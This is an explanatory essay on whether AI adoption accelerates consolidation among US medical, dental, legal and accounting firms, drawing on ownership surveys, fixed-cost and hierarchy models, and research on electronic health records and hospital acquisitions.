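# Does AI Adoption Accelerate the Consolidation of Professional Services Firms?

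## What counts as consolidation among professional firms, and how far had it gone before AI?

Professional services are trades in which people pay for the judgement of a trained, usually licensed, expert. In the United States, medicine, dentistry, law and accounting all developed as trades of small firms whose owners did the work themselves. Consolidation is the movement of professionals, along with their patients and clients, into fewer and larger organisations. Over several decades, many professionals in these four fields have moved into hospital systems, national chains, big partnerships and investor-backed companies.

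Artificial intelligence might speed up consolidation, because large organisations can spread the cost of adopting AI tools over many professionals. It might also slow consolidation down, if cheap tools let a small firm do what once took a large staff. Testing either idea requires a baseline from before these tools spread. 2022 is a reasonable dividing line, because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and most of the drafting and note-taking tools now sold to these professions came later.

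### The forms it takes

An independent practice is a firm whose owners work in it, such as a dental office owned by the two dentists who practise there. A chain is one organisation that owns or manages many practices, such as a dental brand with 200 locations. Horizontal integration joins practices of the same kind, as when two small law firms merge. Vertical integration joins different stages of a service, as when a hospital buys the cardiology practice that sends it patients.

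A roll-up is horizontal integration led by an investor. For example, a private equity fund, which pools outside money to buy companies, might acquire thirty dermatology offices one at a time and run them as a single company. Lite (2021) reports in *Essays on the Economics of Health Care, Productivity, and Market Structure* that such funds have rolled up hundreds of dental practices since 1990. Each deal is small and attracts little notice, but Lite argues that together the deals can have sizable effects on competition.

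### Why the firms stayed small

Part of the reason is that states license all four professions, and many rules also reserve ownership or professional decisions to licence holders. The best known of these, the bar's Rule 5.4, prohibits non-lawyers from owning law firms (Legal Evolution, 2022). In dentistry, Lite describes state restrictions that forbid outsiders to operate clinics directly or make clinical decisions. A firm that only licensed people may own can't sell shares to the public, so it grows on its partners' savings and bank loans, and a retiring owner has to find a buyer with the right licence.

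Habit and geography mattered too, since clients tend to choose an individual professional who is near them. In *The Lawyer Statistical Report*, Carson and Park counted 47,562 US law firms with two or more lawyers in 2005, and 86% of those firms worked in a single community.

Management companies get around the ownership limits by splitting a practice in two. Typically, a dentist-owned company employs the clinicians and makes the clinical decisions, while the management company, which anyone may own, leases the premises, runs the billing and marketing, and collects a fee. In dentistry, the management company is usually called a dental support organisation (DSO). The American Dental Association (ADA) defines affiliation with a DSO broadly. It counts a practice as affiliated if an outside entity manages some or all of its non-clinical functions, according to *HPI: More new dentists affiliated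 with DSOs* in ADA News. A dentist can therefore own a practice that is counted as DSO-affiliated.

### National chains and local markets

Concentration is the share of one market that its largest firms hold, and it can stay the same in every town while national chains grow. The standard measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000.

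Suppose there are 100 towns, each with ten practices of equal size. Every town has an HHI of 1,000, and the country as a whole has an HHI of 10. If a chain buys one practice in each town, it holds 10% of the national market and the national HHI rises to 109, but each town still has ten competitors and an HHI of 1,000. If the chain instead buys five practices in one town, the HHI there triples to 3,000, while the national HHI rises only from 10 to 10.2.

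Local concentration is usually what matters to a patient or client worried about prices. Lite cites research in which mergers of neighbouring hospitals tended to raise prices and mergers of distant hospitals did not. National size matters for other questions, such as how many offices can share one software contract. Official statistics on concentration are mostly national, so they reveal little about how many firms compete in a given city. The U.S. Census Bureau's *New Economic Census Establishment and Firm Size Statistics Available* (2025) announced national tables of the largest firms' revenue. Vertical IQ's *Law Firms*, an industry profile, reports that the 50 largest law firms receive 21% of the industry's revenue nationally.

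Counting firms takes care because the economic census counts establishments, meaning single locations. A chain with 40 offices is one firm but 40 establishments. The main tables in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Legal Services* (2004) also leave out businesses with no paid employees, a relatively large group in the professions, so they omit a lawyer who works alone without staff.

In an example of this confusion, an advisory firm announced in 2026 that dentistry was about 35% consolidated but didn't say what it had measured. DentistryIQ's *Is dentistry really 35% consolidated?* gave three other figures: 16.1% of dentists were affiliated with a DSO, 12.8% were affiliated with private equity, and about two in three worked in a group of some kind. The last figure doesn't show who owns dental practices, because three dentists who own their office together count as a group practice but are still independent.

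### Doctors

Consolidation is best documented in medicine. The American Medical Association (AMA), a national doctors' organisation, has run a benchmark survey since 2012. *Smaller share of doctors in private practice than ever before* (Garvey, 2025) reports the 2024 round, which covered 5,000 doctors. In the table, the 2022 ownership figure comes from the AMA's *Generational trends underlie doctors' move from private practice* and the 2022 private equity figure from its *More physicians move to practices owned by hospitals & private equity groups*.

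| Share of US doctors | 1980s | 2012 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In doctor-owned practices | – | 60.1% | 46.7% | 42.2% |
| In hospital-owned practices | – | 23.4% | – | 34.5% |
| Working directly for a hospital | – | 5.6% | – | 12.2% |
| In private-equity-owned practices | – | – | about 4.5% | 6.5% |
| In practices of 10 or fewer doctors | about 80% | 61.4% | – | 47.4% |
| In practices of 50 or more doctors | under 5% | 12.2% | – | 18.3% |

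Hospitals account for nearly all of the shift. The share of doctors in doctor-owned practices fell by 17.9 percentage points between 2012 and 2024, while the two hospital rows together gained 17.7. Consolidation in medicine has therefore been mostly vertical, and private equity remains a small owner despite the attention it gets. The first row somewhat overstates independence because it includes doctors who are employees of a practice that other doctors own. In 2024, 70.4% of ophthalmologists were in doctor-owned practices, compared with 30.7% of cardiologists.

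The decline looks faster lately, at 2.3 points a year after 2022 compared with 1.3 points a year in the decade before. This is weak evidence of an AI effect, because the sampling error on a two-year change in a survey of this size is roughly two points either way, enough to account for the difference. Doctors whose practices were sold to a hospital, investor or insurer in the past ten years also emphasized other causes. Garvey reports that 70.8% rated the need to negotiate better payment rates as an important reason, 64.9% cited access to costly resources, and 63.6% cited insurers' administrative demands. "Costly resources" could include software as well as scanners, so that answer doesn't rule out AI.

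Researchers had already suggested technology as a cause a decade earlier. I.M. Matters' *Primary care doctors may be consolidating faster than subspecialists* (2016) summarises a study of Medicare data in which the share of doctors in groups of nine or fewer fell from 40.1% to 35.3% between June 2013 and December 2015, while the share in groups of 100 or more rose from 29.6% to 35.1%. These levels differ from the AMA's, probably because the two sources define a group differently. The researchers listed the difficulty of adopting electronic records among the likely reasons, along with new payment contracts, retirements in small practices and younger doctors' preference for large groups. They did not separate the effects of these factors.

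### Dentists

Dentistry has consolidated less, and in a different way. Nearly all dental care takes place in small clinics with no tie to a hospital, as Lite points out, so consolidation is almost entirely horizontal.

The share of dentists working solo fell from about two in three in 1999 to one in two in 2019, according to ADA News. Becker's Dental's *15 stats on dentist independence, ownership* puts it at 34% in 2024, counting dentists at a single location with no colleague. It also reports that 11% worked in organisations with 100 or more locations. The share of dentists who own their practice fell more slowly, from 84.7% in 2005 to 72.5% in 2023.

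The share of dentists affiliated with DSOs rose from 7.2% in 2015 to 16.1% in 2024. ADA News' *More dentists affiliating with DSOs* gives figures of 8.8% for 2017, 10.4% for 2019 and 13% for 2022. This series also steepens after 2022, though the ADA's researchers called their 2019 estimate conservative, and better counting may explain some of the rise. Private equity entered dentistry well before the current AI tools. ADA News' *Private equity affiliation among dentists increases* puts the share of dentists affiliated with private equity at 6.6% in 2015 and 12.8% in 2021.

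Among dentists within ten years of graduating, 26.5% had a DSO affiliation in 2024. That share may not stay as high as the cohort ages, since ADA News' *HPI: Younger dentists still become practice owners, just later in careers* reports that recent graduates still end up buying practices. Chains can also run into financial trouble. DentistryIQ reports that several of the largest DSOs reached restructuring deals with their creditors in the first half of 2026, and lenders took control of one, Affordable Care, after it shed about $975 million of a $1.4 billion debt.

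### Lawyers

Lawyers have become more concentrated in large firms, but small firms and solo practice have remained common. By Carson and Park's count, firms of more than 100 lawyers had 7% of all law-firm lawyers in 1980 and 31% in 2005. (The printed table has 33% for 2005, but its total is 20,000 lawyers short of the sum of its rows.) The share in firms of two to ten lawyers fell from 61% to 39%, although the number of lawyers in them rose. The share of private practitioners who worked alone fell earlier, from 64% in 1960 to 49% in 1980, and was 49% again in 2005.

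Large firms kept growing afterwards. Legal Evolution counts 81 US firms with at least 500 lawyers in 2008 and 97 in 2020, and their combined headcount rose from 74,979 to 111,736, partly through mergers. The average size of firms in the National Law Journal's ranking of the 500 largest rose about 20% in seven years, from 331 lawyers in 2017 (Lovelace, *The NLJ 500*, 2018) to 396 in 2024 (Above the Law, 2025). The whole profession grew by 5.6% in the ten years to 2025, reaching 1.37 million lawyers (ABA Journal, *Number of US lawyers increases for first time since 2020*, 2025).

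The comparison somewhat overstates the gap. Cole Schotz's *The 2026 NLJ 500* (2026) explains that a firm qualifies for the list if it has more lawyers in the United States than in any other country, so some of the growth may be in London or Singapore. Still, Law360's *Largest US Law Firms Saw Biggest Headcount Gains In 2025* reports that domestic headcount also grew faster in 2025, especially among the largest firms.

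Large firms may have grown without taking much work from small ones, because large firms mostly serve businesses, while many small firms serve individuals. Legal Evolution finds that law firms' revenue from businesses rose 31% between 2007 and 2017, while their revenue from individuals rose only 8.6%.

### Accountants

Accounting has the thinnest figures, mostly counts of offices and firms. The U.S. Census Bureau counted 56,720 offices of certified public accountants (CPAs) in 2002, with 431,632 employees. CPA Trendlines (2024) reports about 52,200 firms in 55,000 locations, plus 34,900 accountants working alone. Vertical IQ's *CPA Practices* reports slightly fewer firms, 86% of them with fewer than ten employees, and 527,600 employees in total. The sources don't match exactly, but together they suggest that the number of offices barely changed in two decades while their staff grew by about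 a fifth.

At the other end, CPA Trendlines lists 16 firms with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. The largest, Deloitte, took in $32.66 billion in the United States, but much of that came from consulting, so it's a poor measure of Deloitte's share of accounting. Counts like these would also miss most of the investor purchases of the 2020s, because a firm still counts as one firm after it changes owners.

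### Three claims about AI

Arguments about AI and firm size tend to treat three separate claims as one. The first is that large firms adopt AI sooner. Surveys of AI use by firm size can show whether they do, but adopting early may make no difference if small firms buy the same tool two years later at a lower price.

The second is that firms which adopt AI grow faster. This is harder to establish, because growing firms have more money for software, so growth may lead to adoption rather than the other way round. In 2024, lawyer numbers at the 500 largest law firms rose 5.5% and revenue at the 100 highest-grossing firms rose 13%, but we can't tell from either figure how much AI contributed. Faster growth also doesn't have to hurt independents, since the adopter might be a solo lawyer who can now take on more cases.

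The third claim is that AI causes independent practices to close or sell when they otherwise would not have. Only this claim amounts to faster consolidation. The effect can be slow, as when an owner retires and finds no buyer because the graduates who might have bought the practice preferred a chain with better tools. Any effect has to be measured against the existing trend. If doctor-owned practices kept losing ground at their 2012–2022 pace, their share would drop from 42.2% in 2024 to about 39.5% in 2026 even if AI had no effect. Evidence for the third claim would have to show exits beyond that trend and tie them to AI rather than to payment rates or the age of the owners. AI could also slow consolidation if it keeps some practices independent that would otherwise have sold.

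## When does a technology with fixed costs favour large firms?

The cost of adopting a technology has two parts. The fixed cost of adoption, F, is what a firm pays each year whatever its size, for example to choose a tool, connect it to existing records and keep it secure. The per-user cost, p, is what the firm pays for each professional, usually as a subscription. If the tool saves each professional s a year, a firm with n professionals gains n(s − p) − F. That gain is positive when n is above the break-even size:

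$$n^* = \frac{F}{s - p}$$

Suppose a hypothetical tool has an F of $60,000, a p of $3,000 and an s of $9,000. Each professional contributes $6,000 a year towards the fixed cost, so the tool pays for itself in firms with more than ten professionals. If F falls to $6,000, because the vendor simplifies the product or a subsidy covers the difference, the break-even size drops to one.

### What a buyer gains

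At the higher fixed cost, a two-person practice would lose $24,000 a head by adopting, so it does without. In a 100-person firm the fixed cost comes to only $600 a head, and the tool nets $5,400 a head. A large firm that buys the practice can therefore get about $10,800 a year out of the tool that the two owners couldn't get themselves. (The figure is $12,000 if the buyer already has the tool and its fixed cost doesn't rise.)

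That is small compared with the costs of a sale. Owners who become employees usually keep only part of what their extra effort earns, so they may work less hard. If each professional brings in $300,000 a year, a 1.8% drop in that revenue after the sale cancels the $5,400. The buyer must also pay for lawyers, managers and the move to its own systems. Owners also have alternatives to selling, such as sharing one installation with other practices. A fixed cost of this size probably wouldn't cause many sales on its own, but it could tip the decision for an owner already close to selling.

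A lower fixed cost narrows the large firm's advantage without removing it. With F at $6,000, both firms adopt the tool, but it nets $3,000 a head in the two-person practice and $5,940 in the 100-person firm. A survey of adoption would not show this gap, because both firms have the tool. If large firms pass their savings on to clients, small firms may have to match the lower fees out of smaller savings.

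Small firms have coped with fixed costs before. In *The Returns to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard (2016) estimate that a very small US law office had fixed overheads of about $28,500 a year in 1992. Lawyers in offices without associates (junior lawyers employed by partners) brought in $142,000 each on average. Overheads would have taken about a fifth of that revenue from a lawyer practising alone. Yet solo lawyers made up the same share of private practitioners in 2005 as in 1980, according to Carson and Park.

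### Spreading the cost over many towns

The break-even formula treats a firm as one pool of professionals, but chains grow by adding offices. *The Industrial Revolution in Services* (Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg, 2023) models that kind of growth. One of its examples is the Cheesecake Factory, a restaurant chain whose cooks develop new dishes in a central kitchen in California and teach them to the kitchen managers of every restaurant. The chain pays to develop a dish once, however many restaurants serve it.

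In the model, customers can't travel and the service can't be shipped, so a firm needs an office in every market it serves. It pays a fixed cost F once to be in business at all and a further fixed cost f for each office. Firms differ in productivity, A, which carries over to all of a firm's offices. Markets differ too, and each has a threshold α, the lowest productivity at which an office there covers its costs. A firm's profit in one market is

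$$f\left[\left(\frac{A}{\alpha}\right)^{\sigma-1} - 1\right]$$

where σ, which is greater than one, measures how readily customers switch between firms. The profit is zero when A equals α, and a firm stays out of markets where it would be negative.

Now a new technology arrives. It multiplies productivity by h, a number above one, and raises the firm-level fixed cost from F to h<sup>η</sup>F, where η measures how expensive the improvement is. The cost of an office stays the same. In the slightly simplified version that Lite gives, a firm adopts the technology if

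$$(h^{\eta}-1)\frac{F}{f} < \int_0^{A}\left(\frac{A}{\alpha}\right)^{\sigma-1}(h^{\sigma-1}-1)\,d\Gamma(\alpha) + \int_A^{hA}\left[\left(\frac{hA}{\alpha}\right)^{\sigma-1}-1\right]d\Gamma(\alpha)$$

Γ describes how the thresholds vary across markets. The left side is the extra fixed cost, measured in multiples of the cost of one office. On the right, the first integral is the extra profit in markets the firm already serves, and the second is the profit from markets worth entering only with the new technology. A firm therefore adopts if the technology earns more across its old and new offices than it costs at headquarters.

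Suppose, for illustration, that an office costs $50,000 a year, σ is 3, and the technology raises productivity by 10% for an extra $60,000 a year at headquarters. A firm whose productivity is 20% above the threshold in each of its towns earns $22,000 per office without the technology and $37,120 with it. The gain is $15,120 per office, so four offices are enough to cover the extra cost. The technology also makes some new towns profitable. In a town whose threshold is 5% above the firm's old productivity, an office would lose about $4,600 a year without the technology and earn about $4,900 with it.

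The most productive firms already serve the most markets, so they gain most from adopting. Adoption then lets them enter still more markets, which raises national concentration. Their advantage comes from productivity rather than size, but the two go together in the model because nothing stops a productive firm from growing. In professions where licensing and ownership rules have limited growth, a very productive firm may still have only two people.

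In Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg's account, firms enter new markets by opening offices there. Lite points out that a firm can also enter a market by buying a competitor. This implies that organisations with advanced technology should tend to buy ones without it, and Lite tests this prediction on hospitals.

The model applies less well to work that a firm can do remotely. Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg show that a firm that can serve every client from one office adopts the technology less intensively than an otherwise similar firm that has to be local, because the first firm has no new towns to expand into. Preparing tax returns and reviewing contracts are closer to that case than dentistry is.

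The evidence comes from Census Bureau records on 445 US industries between 1977 and 2013. In industries where firms spread to more locations, employment at their headquarters and research sites also grew, by up to 15% for every 10% increase in establishments per firm. This is consistent with a technology whose costs are incurred centrally. Among hospitals, the share of employment in organisations with more than one site rose sharply, from 15% to 62%.

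The spread of chains didn't make most local markets more concentrated. The top 10% of firms in each industry gained about 15 percentage points of employment share in the smallest cities and nothing in the largest. The leading local firm's share of employment fell by about 35% in the smallest cities, because chains took business from local incumbents. But local concentration did rise in the largest cities when measured by sales. All of this is consistent with the model, but the evidence is mostly correlations across industries, and hospitals had other reasons to join systems, such as bargaining with insurers.

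### Renting instead of owning

A vendor can turn much of a fixed cost into a per-user cost by building a system once and renting it to thousands of firms. Suppose the vendor of the $60,000 tool also offers a rented version with $6,000 in fixed costs and a subscription of $4,500 a head. The break-even size falls from ten professionals to about 1.3, so a two-person practice can now adopt the tool. Firms with more than 36 professionals do better with the original version, because the rented version's higher subscription would add more to their costs than they would save in fixed costs. Renting therefore helps small firms most, though large firms still have somewhat lower costs per head.

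Cloud computing, in which firms rent software and computing power over the internet, provides a test. Caldarola and Fontanelli (2024), in *Scaling up to the cloud*, matched French surveys of about 9,000 firms each to tax and employment records. Firms that bought cloud services grew faster, and the effect was larger for smaller firms. Because fast-growing firms might buy more cloud services, Caldarola and Fontanelli used lightning strikes to predict adoption. Lightning damages network equipment and slows the spread of reliable broadband, which cloud users need. The method is imperfect because bad broadband could also hold a firm back in other ways.

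Two further results support the cost explanation. The extra benefit for small firms came only from rented software for accounting, office work and managing customers, not from rented storage or computing power. Caldarola and Fontanelli also found that firms using big data analysis or e-commerce grew faster, but that small users got no extra benefit. Industries with more cloud use were also slightly less concentrated. However, the surveys represent only firms with ten or more employees, so they leave out many practices of the size that matters here.

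DeStefano, Kneller and Timmis, in *Cloud Computing and Firm Growth*, reach a related result using the arrival of faster fibre broadband. Cloud adoption raised revenue and employment at younger firms but had no effect on the size of established ones. Most independent practices are small but not young, so this result is more informative about new practices than about whether existing ones will survive.

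### Who needs an expert down the hall?

Professionals who form a firm share overheads, and the less experienced can also consult the more experienced. The economist Luis Garicano built a theory of firms on this idea in 2000. In his model, junior staff solve the problems they can and pass the rest to an expert, whose time is scarce. If juniors can solve a share z of their cases, and answering a question takes the expert a fraction t of the time needed for a whole case, one expert can support 1/[t(1 − z)] juniors.

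Suppose juniors can solve 80% of cases, the expert can solve all of them, and answering a junior's question takes the expert half as long as handling a case. One expert can then support ten juniors. Together they solve ten cases in the time they would take to solve nine separately (eight by the juniors and one by the expert), a gain of 11%.

The gain from working together grows when communication takes less time. If the expert can answer a question in a quarter of the time a case takes, the same expert can support 20 juniors, and the gain rises to 18%. Easier access to knowledge has the opposite effect. If software lets juniors solve 95% of cases unaided, the expert could in principle support 40 of them, but the gain would be less than 3%. The ordinary frictions of working in a firm could easily outweigh that, and many juniors would do as well on their own.

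AI could have either effect. A research tool that answers a junior lawyer's question makes knowledge easier to acquire, while a tool that summarises a case file for a partner makes communication easier. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) analyses a version of the theory in which software takes over junior work. In this model, as software takes over more of that work, the number of juniors per expert first falls and then rises, and under some conditions the hierarchy becomes a single layer of people who can handle everything.

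Garicano and Hubbard used 1992 census data on 9,283 law offices to estimate how much hierarchy raises lawyers' output. They reasoned that partners keep hiring associates until the next one would cost as much as he or she brings in, so they could infer how much associates add from hiring and pay. They estimated that hierarchy raised output by at least 30% compared with each lawyer handling only his or her own cases. They note that some of that gain would remain without hierarchies, because clients would get better at taking hard cases straight to the right lawyer.

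The benefits of size were also limited. Garicano and Hubbard estimate that productive time grows roughly with team size to the power of 0.7, so a partner with one associate has the productive time of 1.6 lawyers, and a team of ten has that of five. The average office had only 0.6 associates per partner. They suspect that legal problems are too varied, and take too long to explain, for one expert to support a large team.

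In *Earnings Inequality and Coordination Costs*, Garicano and Hubbard find that the ratios of partners to associates changed between 1977 and 1992 in the way the theory predicts when technology lowers coordination costs. In *Hierarchies, Specialization, and the Utilization of Knowledge* (2004), they find more associates per partner in larger markets, where lawyers specialise more.

A gain of 30% is far larger than the 1.8% in the software example. For law firms, at least, AI's effect on who needs whose advice could matter more than its price.

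### Coordination and constant change

Economists have long asked why one giant firm doesn't employ everyone. A common answer is that people in large organisations lose information as they pass it along and have weaker reasons to pursue the organisation's goals. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) separates this coordination problem from competence, which is how good workers are at their tasks. In its worked example, the best size for a firm is 1.75/(1 − c) − 1 workers, where c measures how well its workers coordinate. A c of 0.75 gives six workers, and a c of 0.9 gives 16 or 17. When c is 1 or more, the formula sets no limit.

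Competence doesn't appear in that formula, so a tool that only makes each professional better at the job raises output without making large firms more attractive. Imas and colleagues suggest that such tools could shrink firms at first, because one manager could get more done with AI agents. Better coordination would tend to make firms larger, but AI agents aren't yet good at coordinating. In one set of tests they cite, teams of agents failed on 41–87% of tasks. Imas and colleagues present these changes in firm size as scenarios that follow from their assumptions, not as forecasts.

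*The Headless Firm* (2026) adds that the effect depends on how quickly a field's knowledge goes out of date. Its examples of fast-changing fields include medicine and law. Large firms have more old systems that depend on one another, so the cost of keeping them current grows faster than the firm does. In the break-even formula, F then varies with firm size. If F grows faster than n, the cost per head rises with size and the large firm's advantage disappears.

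That objection seems strong for systems a firm builds or customises heavily, but weaker for standard software that the vendor updates for everyone. A hospital system with 40 old databases may pay far more than $60,000 to install a tool that a dentist can start using in an afternoon.

### What happened with earlier technology

Most recent studies of information technology (IT) across the whole economy find that it favoured large firms. Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang used Census Bureau data on US firms from 2004 to 2013 to compare IT spending per worker with firm size. An extra $60 of IT spending per worker was associated with an average of two more employees and $1 million more revenue per firm. Some very large companies presumably raise these averages, since a small firm couldn't expect $1 million more revenue from so little extra IT spending.

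The link between IT and revenue grew stronger with firm size and was statistically significant only for larger firms. Firms that spent more on IT also had slightly more establishments, about 0.03% more for each 1% increase in IT per worker. *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration* (Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues, 2023), a later version with about 5,000 firms, still finds higher sales and concentration, but smaller and less certain effects on employment. Firms may find it harder to grow revenue faster than staff in a profession where a licensed person has to see each patient.

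Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues (2025) check that IT drives growth, and not the reverse, by using the share of an industry's workers in sedentary jobs to predict its IT spending, since people at desks use computers more. The method comes from Bessen (2017). *Industry Concentration and Information Technology* found a strong link between proprietary IT and rising concentration in US industries, enough to account for much of the rise. Proprietary systems are those firms develop for their own use, so they have high fixed costs almost by definition. The method assumes that desk-based industries didn't become more concentrated for some unrelated reason, and this assumption is hard to check.

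Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard (2019), in *Information Technology and Returns to Scale*, found that larger French firms use IT more intensively than smaller ones in the same industry, and they argue that IT helps firms overcome the organisational limits to growth. A fall in IT prices then benefits large firms most. If a small firm spends $1,000 a head on IT and a large one spends $3,000, halving the price saves them $500 and $1,500 a head respectively. In the 2020 version of the paper, falling IT prices explain about half of the rise in French market concentration after 1990. The published version (2024) says they can explain "much of the changes".

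Dhyne, Konings and colleagues also find in *The Return on Information Technology* that larger firms get higher returns from IT. Across all firms, an extra euro of IT added €1.38 of value on average.

*Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?*, an industry-level study from 1994, found instead that IT investment was associated with a shift towards smaller firms. One explanation is that IT also makes it cheaper to buy services from outsiders, so a company can do less in-house. Industry matters too, as average firm size in the United States has fallen in manufacturing but risen in services.

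These studies make it more likely than not that a costly, customised technology favours large firms. They are weaker evidence about software that a practice can rent by the month, because the US firm data end in 2013 and the cloud results suggest that a technology's cost structure matters more than whether it counts as IT.

### Telling the two accounts apart

The two accounts differ less in who adopts AI first than in what they imply for small practices over the following years.

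| Evidence | If fixed costs dominate | If cheap tools dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Practices just below the break-even size | Sell or close more often than those just above it | Sell or close at about the same rate |
| Adoption gap between large and small firms | Persists long after the tool goes on sale | Closes as vendors cut setup costs |
| Practices that buyers choose | Mostly ones without the tool, which the buyer then installs | No clear link with the tool |
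| New independent practices | Become rarer | Become more common, including ones founded by people leaving large firms |

The most convincing test would use a change in fixed costs that affected only some practices, such as a vendor launching a version without setup costs in a few states first. Researchers could then compare sales and closures among practices with similar sizes, owner ages and payment rates. Without such a comparison, they could attribute a sale to the practice's lack of the tool when the owner might have been close to retirement and seen no point in buying new software.

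It would also help to compare different tools within one profession, as Caldarola and Fontanelli did across French firms. If practices that rent a standard AI tool stay independent while custom systems help chains expand, the average effect of "AI adoption" could be near zero and hide both effects. Studies also need to count new practices, because a study that recorded only sales and closures could find consolidation even in a profession where just as many people were leaving large firms to start their own.

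## Did electronic health records push hospitals and doctors into larger organisations?

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software a hospital or practice uses to manage its patients' records. In 2009 Congress passed the HITECH Act, which paid hospitals and doctors to adopt EHRs. *Organizational Innovation in Health Care* (Haque, 2015) reports that the share of hospitals with at least a basic system rose from under 10% in 2008 to almost 60% in 2013.

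Most of the evidence shows that joining a larger organisation led hospitals, and probably doctors too, to adopt better electronic health records (EHRs). There is much less evidence that the cost of the software led them to join. EHRs can look like an earlier case of expensive software driving consolidation because hospitals were merging and buying doctors' practices in the same years that EHRs spread.

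### What an EHR cost

Haque estimates that an EHR costs an average 200-bed hospital $20 million to install and about $3 million a year to run. A doctors' practice paid $8,000–16,000 per doctor at the start and roughly a fifth of that each year afterwards. At those rates, a two-doctor practice would spend $16,000–32,000 on installation and then $3,200–6,400 a year.

These prices rise with the number of doctors, so they are mostly per-user costs in the break-even formula. Much of the fixed cost was probably the owners' time. The partners in a small practice had to choose a system, set it up and reorganise the office around it themselves, while a large group could hire someone to do it. Doctors also saw fewer patients while they learned the software. Haque mentions the lost time but doesn't give a figure for it, so these prices aren't enough to calculate a break-even size.

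Large organisations could pay far more. Partners HealthCare, a network of hospitals around Boston, replaced its many records systems with a single one from Epic Systems. Fortune (2015) put the cost at $1.2 billion. Becker's Hospital Review's *Partners HealthCare launches Epic EHR for $1.2B* reports that this was double the original estimate. The project took three years, and Partners hired 600 employees and consultants for it. Lite adds that the new system caused turmoil among the staff, who had to learn unfamiliar ways of recording data and cope with a flood of notifications. Some of the network's hospitals had to cut the number of patient visits.

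Partners had 10 hospitals and 6,000 doctors, so it spent $200,000 per doctor. That isn't comparable with the figure for a small practice, because the software also had to run hospital wards. But being large clearly didn't make the software cheap for Partners, and having so many old systems to replace probably added to the cost. Its size did allow it to absorb a $600 million overrun. A small hospital whose costs doubled might have had to borrow heavily or cut services.

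Lite reports that EHRs take up to a third of hospitals' capital investment in a year. Hospitals' costs also tend to rise for the first several years after a large installation before they fall. A hospital that is short of cash might look for a parent organisation to support it financially during those years. Wetzel County Hospital, for example, signed a letter of intent to merge with the larger WVU Health, and its chief executive, David Hess, called WVU's Epic system "the most important piece of the puzzle".

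### Lagging hospitals and the systems that bought them

Lite tested whether stories like this one are typical. The data cover between 5,166 and 5,473 hospitals a year from 2008 to 2015. Lite scored each hospital's EHR from 0 to 7 on a scale used by the Healthcare Information and Management Systems Society, an industry body. A hospital at stage 0 lacks a full set of laboratory, pharmacy and radiology systems. At stage 4, doctors enter orders on a computer that helps them catch mistakes, and at stage 5 they write their notes in structured templates. A stage 7 hospital has a complete electronic record and can exchange data with other organisations. The average score rose from 2.9 to 5.9 over the period, or about 0.43 points a year.

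Lite then matched the scores to a list of hospital acquisitions up to 2014. The number of hospitals acquired each year ranged from 78 in 2008 to 279 in 2013. The basic method compares the rise in a hospital's score in the year after its acquisition with the rise at other hospitals in the same state and year. A stricter version compares each acquired hospital with itself in other years, after removing the national trend.

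Both versions give an extra rise of about 0.14 points, or about a third of the usual yearly rise. That is equivalent to one in seven acquired hospitals climbing one more stage than it otherwise would have. The extra gain grew to between 0.26 and 0.29 points after two years. Acquired hospitals don't appear to have been pulling ahead before their acquisitions, which makes it more likely that the mergers caused the gain.

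Lite's alternative estimates show that the effect is fairly fragile. As a rule of thumb, an estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

| Lite's comparison | Extra rise in the first year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals in the same state and year | 0.141 | 0.063 |
| The same hospital in other years | 0.137 | 0.063 |
| Hospitals reweighted to be similar in size and local competition | 0.146 | 0.049 |
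| Hospitals with the same starting score | 0.102 | 0.056 |
| Allowing for local unemployment | 0.105 to 0.118 | 0.063 |
| Allowing for lasting differences between hospital systems | 0.059 to 0.079 | 0.052 to 0.085 |

The last row is less damaging than it looks, because removing differences between parents may remove part of the merger's effect. Lite argues that one way a merger could improve a hospital's IT is by giving it a better-run parent.

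The gains were concentrated among lagging hospitals, which Lite defines as those scoring 4 or less. Those that were acquired gained about 0.3 points more than those that were not. Advanced hospitals gained nothing from being acquired, perhaps because they had little room to improve, and in one version of the analysis their scores fell by 0.1 points.

The buyer mattered as well. Hospitals bought by advanced systems, meaning those with at least one hospital above stage 4, gained about 0.2 points relative to the comparison group, while hospitals bought by less advanced systems fell about 0.5 points behind it. Lite writes that hospitals with advanced buyers gained about 0.7 points more than they would have otherwise, but that figure is the gap between the two groups of acquired hospitals.

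We would expect this pattern if buyers extend their own software to the hospitals they acquire. Research that Lite cites found that about a third of acquired hospitals switched to the EHR vendor most common among the buyer's hospitals. But a hospital system with an advanced EHR bought a lagging hospital in only 245 of the 866 acquisitions where Lite had scores for both sides. In 561, both sides were behind, so the buyer had no advanced EHR to offer at the time, though the merged organisation might have been able to afford a better one later.

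Lite's scores measure what a hospital had installed, but two hospitals with the same score may use their software very differently. *Single-Vendor Electronic Health Record Use Is Associated With Greater Opportunities* has data on how 1,902 hospitals used their software in 2018. Hospitals that belonged to a system had about six times the odds of using all of their EHR's tools for evaluating care and operations, rather than none. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that systems' advantage extended beyond installing software to using it.

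### Did weak technology lead to a sale?

A hospital's score might improve after a merger because it sold itself to get a better EHR, as Hess described, or because it sold for an unrelated reason and the new owner then replaced its software. Technology caused the merger only in the first case. To tell the two cases apart, we need to know whether lagging hospitals were more likely to be sold.

Lite's results don't support the introduction's claim that a low score is a significant predictor of being acquired. Among hospitals in the same state and year, an extra point on the scale reduced the chance of acquisition in the following year by 0.01 percentage points, practically zero. When Lite compared each hospital with itself over time, an extra point reduced the chance by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, but Lite describes these estimates as not statistically significant. A version using a different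 statistical model is significant only by the loosest conventional standard.

The data are too imprecise to establish an effect or to rule out a large one. Lite puts the average hospital's chance of acquisition at 2% to 4% a year. If the 0.3 figure were right, a hospital three stages behind would face an extra risk of nearly one percentage point a year, which is large by comparison.

Hospital systems with good IT bought more hospitals, but improving their IT didn't make them more likely to buy. The initial results were stronger for buyers, with each extra point on a hospital's score associated with about 11% higher odds that its system would make an acquisition the next year. That link disappeared when Lite compared each hospital with itself over time.

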